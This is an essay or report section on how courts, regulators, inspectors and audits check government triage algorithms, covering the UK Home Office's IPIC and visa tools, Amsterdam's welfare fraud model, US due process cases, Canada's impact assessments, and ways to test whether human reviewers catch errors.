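Both arguments are sound for some of the inputs. People can't change their age or nationality to move down a list, so revealing how the tool treats these would help few of them evade enforcement, but it would help outsiders check for discrimination. People have some control over when they make a new application that delays their removal. But immigration lawyers already know which applications do that, so knowing IPIC's rules may give little extra advantage. The department has a good reason to withhold details of forthcoming operations.

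The ICO upheld the redactions in November 2024, relying partly on examples it could not publish. It also accepted that IPIC does not make automated decisions or use profiling, and only recommends which case a caseworker should work on next.

The ICO's decision was about freedom of information, and the ICO said the complainant's data protection points were not directly relevant to it. The decision is therefore weak authority on whether IPIC complies with data protection law. It is also hard to understand why the ICO accepted that IPIC involves no profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, behaviour or location, and software can do that without learning from past cases. Privacy International says that the Home Office accepts in its own data protection assessment that IPIC involves profiling.

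The ICO's later hospital example also weakens the argument that a tool which only prioritises cases makes no decisions. The comparison isn't exact, because patients want to be near the front of the queue, while a high place on IPIC's list brings someone closer to enforcement. A caseworker also has to review IPIC's recommendation before the Home Office acts on it. If that review is real, the Home Office has a better case than a hospital that lets software alone decide the order of its patients.

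The ICO noted that anyone can ask the Home Office for a copy of their own data. This can work. In December 2024 Duncan Lewis Solicitors found references to the IPIC tool in files that the department had disclosed about the firm's clients. But most people would not know to look for the acronym in a long file, and those who found it would still not learn why the tool had selected them.

### The complaint and the regulator's other powers

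On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to investigate IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep their GPS tags. It alleges that the Home Office does not tell people enough about the tools, lacks a clear legal basis for them, and processes more data than it needs. It also argues that human review is sometimes so limited that decisions are in effect fully automated. Privacy International estimates that the tools have affected tens of thousands of people.

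Privacy International wants an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office processing data with its immigration enforcement algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still listed no outcome at the end of May 2026.

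The law changed while the complaint was pending. If some of IPIC's recommendations since February 2026 were found to be automated decisions, that would no longer make them unlawful in most cases, as long as the Home Office provided the new safeguards. But IPIC uses markers of poor health, so the stricter rule for sensitive data could still apply. The safeguards would benefit migrants, because the Home Office would have to tell them about the decisions.

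In October 2026 Open Rights Group criticised the Home Office for refusing or redacting answers to questions about its AI tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. The group discussed IPIC as one of these tools. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

The ICO has acted against the Home Office in a case that did not depend on who made a decision. After an earlier complaint by Privacy International, the ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning because the department had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its pilot to track up to 600 migrants with GPS tags. It took this action about a year and a half after discussions with the department began in August 2022.

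In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border watch-listing system introduced two years earlier. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. Users could not correct the records themselves. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the team that had corrected errors in the previous system, but that team had no power to change Helios. The Home Office also told staff not to include personal information when they reported a mistake, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. After the department set up a temporary reporting system, officers raised more than 6,500 incidents, and by March 2026 it had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

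The officers in the Helios case noticed errors and tried to fix them, but lacked the means. Their experience supports the ICO's view that a reviewer needs power as well as attention. It also suggests that ordinary duties to keep data accurate may protect people from bad triage more reliably than rules on automated decisions, because an agency can't avoid those duties by showing that a human was involved.

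### Hearings in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. People who challenge benefit software often rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which protects them when the state takes away something they are legally entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments before giving her a hearing. The state had to tell her the reasons and give her a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and an impartial official had to base the decision on the rules and the evidence presented at the hearing.

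*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirement more flexible. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to cause mistakes, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. Evidence about a tool's errors can affect this assessment. If reviewers reverse 85% of a computer's fraud findings, as they did in Michigan, an agency will struggle to argue that a prior hearing would add little.

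In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula Idaho used to set their Medicaid care budgets. The state had cut some budgets without adequately explaining why. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected the plaintiffs until the state gave proper notice. In 2016 the trial court found that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state had built it from a small set of records after discarding most of the data it had collected.

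In Arkansas, an algorithm reduced the hours of home care that the state gave many disabled people. During the litigation, their lawyers discovered that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. But the Arkansas Supreme Court, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), upheld an order against the new method because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. The patients did not have to prove anything about the algorithm's accuracy to make that claim.

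In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a case over Michigan's false fraud findings, the state's supreme court held that people could seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The $20 million settlement over MiDAS followed.

Hearings worked in these cases because the state had taken something identifiable from each person. Triage often harms people before the state takes anything from them. Someone waiting for scarce housing usually has no legal entitlement to it, so she may have no right to a hearing when an algorithm ranks her near the bottom of the list. Parents can contest the removal of their child in court, but they generally get no hearing on whether a score of 17 should have led to an investigation.

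### Reasons in Canada

When Canada refuses a visa or permit, the applicant can ask the Federal Court to decide whether the refusal was reasonable. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit objected to the use of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays many applications at once. The judge held that an officer had made the decision, though with input "assembled by artificial intelligence". The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI. The judge considered whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether AI was used, and upheld the refusal.

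Under this approach, applicants avoid the SCHUFA problem because they don't have to prove how strongly the officer relied on the software. If the recorded reasons don't address important evidence, a court can set the refusal aside regardless of who or what wrote them. The Federal Court has done this in many visa cases.

The court sees the recorded reasons and the file, but not the officer's screen. If an officer refuses an applicant with a standard sentence and the file contains some support for it, a judge may find the refusal reasonable without being able to tell whether the officer ever opened the applicant's four-page letter. A judge also can't tell from one file whether the layout of a spreadsheet has made refusals more common across thousands of applications.

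### Does human review legitimise bad tools?

Much of this law treats a human reviewer as a safeguard. Ben Green challenges this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He concludes that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and let their own biases influence both decisions. His experiments with Yiling Chen also found that people often make poor use of risk scores.

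Green also argues that these policies make matters worse by making faulty tools seem safe. A government that could not defend a tool on its merits can point to the officer who makes the final decision. If the tool then causes harm, the blame tends to fall on that officer instead of on the people who bought or designed it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its calculation secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and relied on judges' ability to weigh it against other information. Human discretion thus became a reason to accept a tool that the defendant could not examine. The dispute over the Home Office's IPIC tool is similar, since the department answers questions about the tool's rules partly by stressing that caseworkers can reject their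 output.

The strongest reply to Green is that some officers catch errors. Allegheny County's screeners avoided many of the mistakes that its faulty scores could have caused, and in Grimon and Mills' Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when teams could see the score. These results come from real offices, whereas much of the evidence against human oversight comes from experiments with members of the public. The office results show that Green's first argument is too broad. People can oversee a tool when they have the original records, information the tool lacks, and time to use both.

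His second argument still holds, because an agency can benefit from the reputation of human review without providing those conditions. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Officers correct 40 of those mistakes but wrongly reject 20 good recommendations, so their review reduces the errors to 80. If the office made only 70 errors before it bought the tool, people are now worse off, even though officers have the authority, training and time that the law requires. The ICO's criteria would not detect this, since they concern the reviewer's position and conduct rather than her results.

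Green would require agencies to justify a tool before using it, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and then submit that justification to democratic review. Agencies should have to provide this evidence, but applying the requirement too strictly could block useful tools, because the Colorado benefit became visible only after staff had used the score on real families. A limited trial would be a reasonable way to get the evidence.

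His criticism also applies less to appeals than to routine checks before a decision. A caseworker checking a recommendation may have little besides the records that produced it. Someone hearing an appeal also has the affected person there to explain that a jail record belongs to someone else or that they earned nothing in March. These explanations make errors much easier to find, but only in the cases of people who appeal. Successful Robodebt appeals helped only the people who brought them.

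## Checks on whole systems: impact assessments, registers, inspections, audits and trials

An appeal corrects one decision but doesn't change the tool. Checks on the whole system are meant to find faults that affect everyone, ideally before anyone has to appeal. In some, the agency describes its own tool. In others, outsiders examine it, and a few test how well officers catch its mistakes.

### Forms that agencies fill in about themselves

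Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since 2020. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns risk points for answers about the decision, the people affected and the data. A system is level I if its total is up to 25% of the maximum, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV above that. At levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

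Departments also earn points for precautions, such as having a process for testing data for bias. If a department gets at least 80% of these points, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system that scored 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where software may decide without a person. The department gets this reduction for reporting that it has a process, whether or not the process has ever found a fault.

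According to the Government of Canada's *Using technology responsibly*, the immigration department tests every tool before launch and regularly monitors its results afterwards. The document includes no figures on the test results. Das and colleagues thought the department's impact assessment had missed much of the harm that delays cause visa applicants, a natural weakness when the people completing the assessment aren't waiting for visas themselves.

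From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk AI systems. They must describe who the system will affect, how it might harm those people, how staff will oversee it and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, then send the results to a regulator. Because the duty doesn't apply yet, there is no evidence on whether it leads agencies to change or stop a tool.

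Registers ask for less. An agency publishes a description of its tool so that outsiders know it exists:

| Check | When the agency completes it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian impact assessment | Before use, and again if the system's functions change | The answers and the score |
| EU rights assessment | Before first use | A summary, except in policing and migration |
| UK transparency record | When the tool is in use or in a public pilot | Its purpose, data and human oversight |
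| Dutch register entry | At any stage, even after the agency has dropped the tool | Its purpose, data and list of impact assessments |

In February 2024 the UK government committed to making transparency records compulsory for its departments, but no law enforces this. By January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. A few months earlier, Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* (2024) had reported more than fifty tools in the charity's own register, most found through research such as freedom of information requests. The two lists cover different sets of public bodies, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many records are missing. Even so, a charity should not be able to find more tools through research than the government discloses. In written evidence to Parliament in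 2025, Public Law Project asked for a legal duty to publish the records, but the Data (Use and Access) Act passed without one.

The Dutch register had a similar gap. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024 and found 433 AI systems, about 5% of which were in the register.

A register can't stop the use of a tool by itself, but it gives journalists, lawyers and the people affected something to ask about. The agency must keep its entry accurate after problems emerge, and Amsterdam's entry for a welfare model shows how that can fail.

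### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so the city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that ended in rejection. It also wanted to avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened, using figures the city calculated for the reporters.

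The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background. It learned from past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. To find out whether it was fair, the city had to choose a definition of fairness, and the definitions disagreed. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
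|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure, because flags on them were more often wrong, and treated foreign applicants worse by the other three. When the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, no adjustment can equalise every measure at once. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

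The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The caseworkers' own selection was biased against women, whom they wrongly picked out more often than men. To correct the model, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants whose files had not. This removed most of the bias by nationality.

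From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on every new application. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the chance of one finding a real problem barely changed. The city dropped the project in November.

The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so a model trained on those cases would greatly overestimate how many people needed investigation. A higher threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The city also made the results harder to interpret by entirely replacing the caseworkers' selection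 with the model's. If it had sent a random half of applications through the old process, it could have compared the two over the same months and on similar applicants.

Before the pilot, Amsterdam had completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical review, none of which stopped the model. The city stopped it because officials had set goals that the model could fail, measured the results on real applications and accepted them. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city had been confident of success when it first shared its documents, which makes the decision to stop more impressive.

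The register gives a different impression. City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for the model, marks it as out of use. But the version last changed in September 2025 still says that the model picks out suspicious applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. It omits the pilot's results. It also describes instructions and training to prevent automation bias, but gives no evidence that they worked. Requiring agencies to add test results to a tool's entry when they retire it would take little effort and would help the next city considering building one.

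### What outside auditors can reach

Auditors can test claims that a register only lists, if they can get the data. Eticas had to study VioGén without the Spanish ministry's records, while the ACLU's auditors had enough Allegheny data to rebuild the model and try other designs. Amsterdam gave reporters partial access. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' files, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and gave them totals for eight demographic groupings at each stage of the project.

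This arrangement protects applicants and could work for many agencies, but the auditor has to trust the agency's calculations. Lighthouse saw no sign that the city had altered any figures, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An agency could reduce the problem by freezing a copy of the data and code at each stage and letting a regulator run the same tests.

Audits often come after a tool has been in use for years, when the agency has strong reasons to defend it. Some agencies have not done even a basic check. Rotterdam told Lighthouse it had never run the code that would show whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

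### The borders inspector visits the visa offices

An inspector can see how staff use a tool on an ordinary day, which data alone won't show. The UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration warned in 2017 that the Home Office's visa streaming tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". The department used it for another three years, until the 2020 court challenge, when government lawyers wrote that use would stop pending a redesign, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

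The replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, had its own inspection in the winter of 2022–23. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, reports that inspectors visited offices in Croydon and Liverpool and drew a random sample of 100 applications. The tool had routed 96 of them correctly. Another three should have moved to the complex stream later, and one was routed wrongly. In one week in Croydon, extra checks on applications the tool had picked out found 80 to 100 forgeries, many more than before.

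The tool contained 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applicants to the complex stream. A ministerial authorisation made it lawful to examine certain nationalities more closely, but each profile still needed an equality impact assessment. Ten of the 45 assessments were overdue for review, most by 17 to 65 weeks. Inspectors read ten assessments closely and judged the quality generally very good, but five cited Wikipedia for statistics, and one of those links led to an article about a different nationality. One profile covered a broad group of applicants on the grounds that about 6% of them had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

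Some managers treated equality impact assessments (EIAs) as proof of compliance. When inspectors asked one manager how the tool's design took account of equality law, the manager answered, "It's in the EIA. Every question you've asked, is answered in the EIA." But the main assessment contained nothing about a rule that routed one age group automatically. Officials later assessed that rule separately, but only for one visa centre, even though the department was already applying it worldwide.

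The assessments also said routing would have a minimal effect on service. Inspectors checked this against all the applications received on one day. Staff decided 92% of non-complex applications within 15 working days, but only 50% of complex ones and 30% of applications that a junior officer had moved up to the complex stream.

The most important discoveries were outside the tool, where an audit of the software would have missed them. One office kept a digital notebook of warning signs that worked like a second set of risk profiles but had no equality assessment. In another case, staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors couldn't establish a legal basis for this.

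Inspectors also looked for signs that routing influenced decisions. They found none in 81 of the 100 files. In the other 19, officers had written that they took the routing into account, but staff said this was standard wording. Officers said they ignored the routing and judged the evidence, and the ones inspectors watched appeared to do so. This is mildly reassuring, but officers can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and those being observed knew it. Neal did not compare decisions on similar applications with and without the label, which would have been a better test.

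The Home Office (2023) accepted all five recommendations and said in April 2023 that it had carried out four. It reviewed the risk profiles, concluded that none needed to change, and set new review dates. It reminded staff to follow only published guidance. It also made the tool permanent in response to a recommendation that it declare its long-term plans. A version for family applications followed, according to Home Office guidance (2025).

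The inspection therefore led to better paperwork and meetings about a tool that the department kept and extended. The response doesn't show whether the unofficial lists disappeared. Staff adopted the practice because it saved them time, so a reminder is a weak remedy, and only a return visit could show whether it worked. An inspector can recommend changes but can't order them, so the effect of an inspection depends largely on whether somebody with more power reads the report.

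### The sham-marriage tool survives a challenge

The Home Office also triages couples whose planned marriages registrars have referred to it. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021), it has done this since April 2019 with a machine learning model trained on three years of earlier referrals. The tool passes or fails each couple. A couple who fail may have to wait 70 days instead of 28 to marry, while officers interview them about their relationship.

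openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* reports that registrars referred 107,432 cases between 2016 and 2022. The department dropped about 92,000 within the normal waiting period and extended 15,000 for investigation. It found 1,319 shams. If all of those came from the extended cases, about 9% of investigations found one. These years include manual triage before 2019, so the figure can't show how well the model works, but most couples who went through an investigation were not found to be faking their relationship.

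Public Law Project began a legal challenge in February 2023. It argued that Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians failed disproportionately often, and that the department might not be reviewing every failure by hand. It could rely on a tribunal's finding in a separate case about disclosure, in which the judges accepted that the tool would cause "some indirect discrimination" but let the department keep the criteria secret. Because that was a freedom of information case, the tribunal could note the likely discrimination but had no power to stop it. The Upper Tribunal dismissed an appeal in 2024, according to New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2024).

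Unlike the visa streaming tool, this triage seems to have continued. Staff guidance from the Home Office (2025) still describes a process that assesses couples against risk factors and gives each a pass or fail. It requires a decision maker to look again before a failure extends the waiting period. This addresses one of the charity's complaints, though the guidance doesn't establish that the challenge led to the requirement. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists red and green marriage flags among the tools the department is testing or using, and calls for a robust public register of government AI.

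The two cases suggest that litigation can achieve what warnings and assessments don't, but not consistently. Campaigners knew that the streaming tool graded people by nationality, but they had to guess at the marriage tool's criteria because they could see only that some nationalities failed more often. Keeping a tool's inputs secret therefore protects it from legal challenge as well as from couples who might try to cheat it.

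### When software works as a rule

US federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule becomes binding. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that some software should go through the same process before an agency uses it, because such software limits what officials can decide as firmly as a written rule would.

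Talbert's clearest example is a risk assessment that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses when it decides whom to detain. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the software could make, and one study estimated that releases fell by half, though no regulation had changed. The argument is harder to make about eCAT, which guides disability examiners through required fields without recommending an outcome. Talbert worries that if the software doesn't allow for a lawful line of reasoning, that reasoning never appears in the record. A judge who reads the record can't tell that the examiner had no way to enter it.

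Talbert would require public rule-making only for software that officials must use in decisions about legally protected interests, that restricts the lawful reasoning open to them, and whose structure becomes part of the record that courts review. Small changes to a screen or a threshold would not normally require it. These conditions keep the proposal workable, but the third would exclude much of triage, because a hotline score or a place in a queue can change what happens to a family long before there is any record for a court to review.

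The main drawback is delay. Comment periods usually last a month or two, and the whole process often takes more than a year. This holds up repairs as well as harmful changes. In one update, the Social Security Administration altered eCAT so that examiners could no longer accidentally base a decision on a particular rule. If those accidents were producing wrong decisions, a year of consultation would have let them continue for another year. An agency could instead make an urgent change immediately and publish it the same day, with the change expiring after six months unless the agency had completed the public process by then.

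The duty to give public notice has stopped one tool, the Arkansas algorithm that cut home care hours. But public comments are unlikely to reveal whether officers will defer to a tool, since nobody knows that until officers use it.

### Testing whether officers catch errors

An agency could measure deference by having officers record a judgement before they see the score. Suppose caseworkers do this for 500 files and disagree with the tool on 100, then change their minds on 70 and stand by their view on 30. The first judgements show that they disagreed with the tool in a fifth of cases and usually gave way, whereas the override rate of 6% could be mistaken for almost constant agreement. The first judgements don't show whether giving way was right, and staff who know that a score is coming may put little thought into them. The agency could check for that by withholding the score on a few files,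 so that the first answer has to stand.

Requiring officers to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it would even out the effort, but they may fall back on stock phrases. In 19 of the inspected visa files, the note about routing was standard text from which inspectors learned nothing. The same inspection also found unequal effort in checking applications. A manager said that, for one nationality, staff sent applications for extra checks only when an officer wanted to approve them, and a refusal could go ahead without any. These checks will catch undeserved approvals but not undeserved refusals.

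Neither method shows how often officers catch mistakes, because the agency doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. The agency can measure this by planting errors. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could take closed files with known answers, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into the normal queue, with a safeguard that removes them before anyone acts on them.

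If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but another 100 would probably give a slightly different result. The usual 95% interval is:

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.6 ± 0.096

The true rate is therefore likely to be between about 50% and 70%. That range is narrow enough to reject a claim that officers catch nearly everything, but too wide to judge a training course. If they catch 70 of 100 after the course, the true change could be anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 23. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 70%, the agency would need more than 350 planted errors before the course and as many after it.

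The calculation also assumes that each error is an independent test. If ten officers each get ten planted errors, and some officers are much more careful than others, the 100 results contain less information than 100 independent results would. With moderate differences between officers, the interval might widen to between 47% and 73%. Spreading the errors across more officers would narrow it.

The burden on staff can be small. Ten caseworkers who each handle 60 files a day would see 10,000 files in about 17 working days, so planting one file in every hundred would produce the 100 errors.

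The agency should also include some correct recommendations, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every error. It should give the same files to other officers without any recommendation. If 25% of them make the same mistake, the tool accounts for only about 15 percentage points of the 40% miss rate on the planted error.

Staff may see the tests as a trap, and managers might use them to punish individuals. Publishing results only for whole offices would reduce that fear. It would also make the results more useful, because a low catch rate usually reflects the time, records and screen that officers have as much as their diligence. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that the agency already knows its tool makes, such as a mismatched birth date.

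### Trials before full use

Planted errors test the review, but finding out whether the tool makes people better off requires comparing cases handled with and without it, preferably assigned at random. The child protection trials have shown that agencies can do this with real families, but the results varied so much from place to place that success in one county is poor evidence of success in the next. Amsterdam's pilot shows what an agency cannot learn without a comparison group.

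The usual objection to a trial, that it withholds a useful tool from half of the people it could help, assumes the tool is useful, which is what the trial is supposed to find out. A stronger objection is that many agencies are too small. Suppose 1% of children in a county suffer a serious injury each year, and a tool could reduce that to 0.8%. A trial would need about 35,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Grimon and Mills had 4,681 altogether. A small county would have to join with others or measure a more common outcome, such as all hospital visits for injuries, which is further from the harm it most wants to prevent.

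Staggered introduction is often easier than a conventional trial. If an agency can train only two of its 20 offices each month, it can choose the order at random and compare the offices that have the tool with those still waiting. Every office eventually gets the tool. But anything else that changes during those months can distort the comparison, and staff who move to a waiting office will bring habits they learned from the tool.

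Green proposes that agencies must first show that their human review works, which goes further than recommending trials. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, which has the data, and it could no longer offer a job description as evidence. Amsterdam, for example, would have had to show that its training against automation bias changed what caseworkers did.

The old way of working never had to pass such a test. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and nobody measured this until the city had a model to compare them with. If only new tools are tested, an agency may keep a worse process because it is familiar. It would be fairer to give both the same test and compare how many people are wrongly treated under each.

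Someone also has to set the pass mark. A catch rate of 60% may be acceptable for a tool that sorts library fines but not for one that triggers home visits. An agency that chooses the mark after seeing its results will probably pass, so it should publish the mark beforehand and have a regulator or university run the test. The agency could get permission for a limited trial by passing planted-error tests on old files, and for full use only if the trial succeeds.

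Permission to use a tool that has passed a trial should expire, because staff leave, the tool changes, and its effects can fade, as the score's did within two years in Haim and Vaithianathan's study. If an agency kept hiding the recommendation on a small random share of cases after the trial, it would have a current comparison of cases with and without it whenever the permission came up for renewal.
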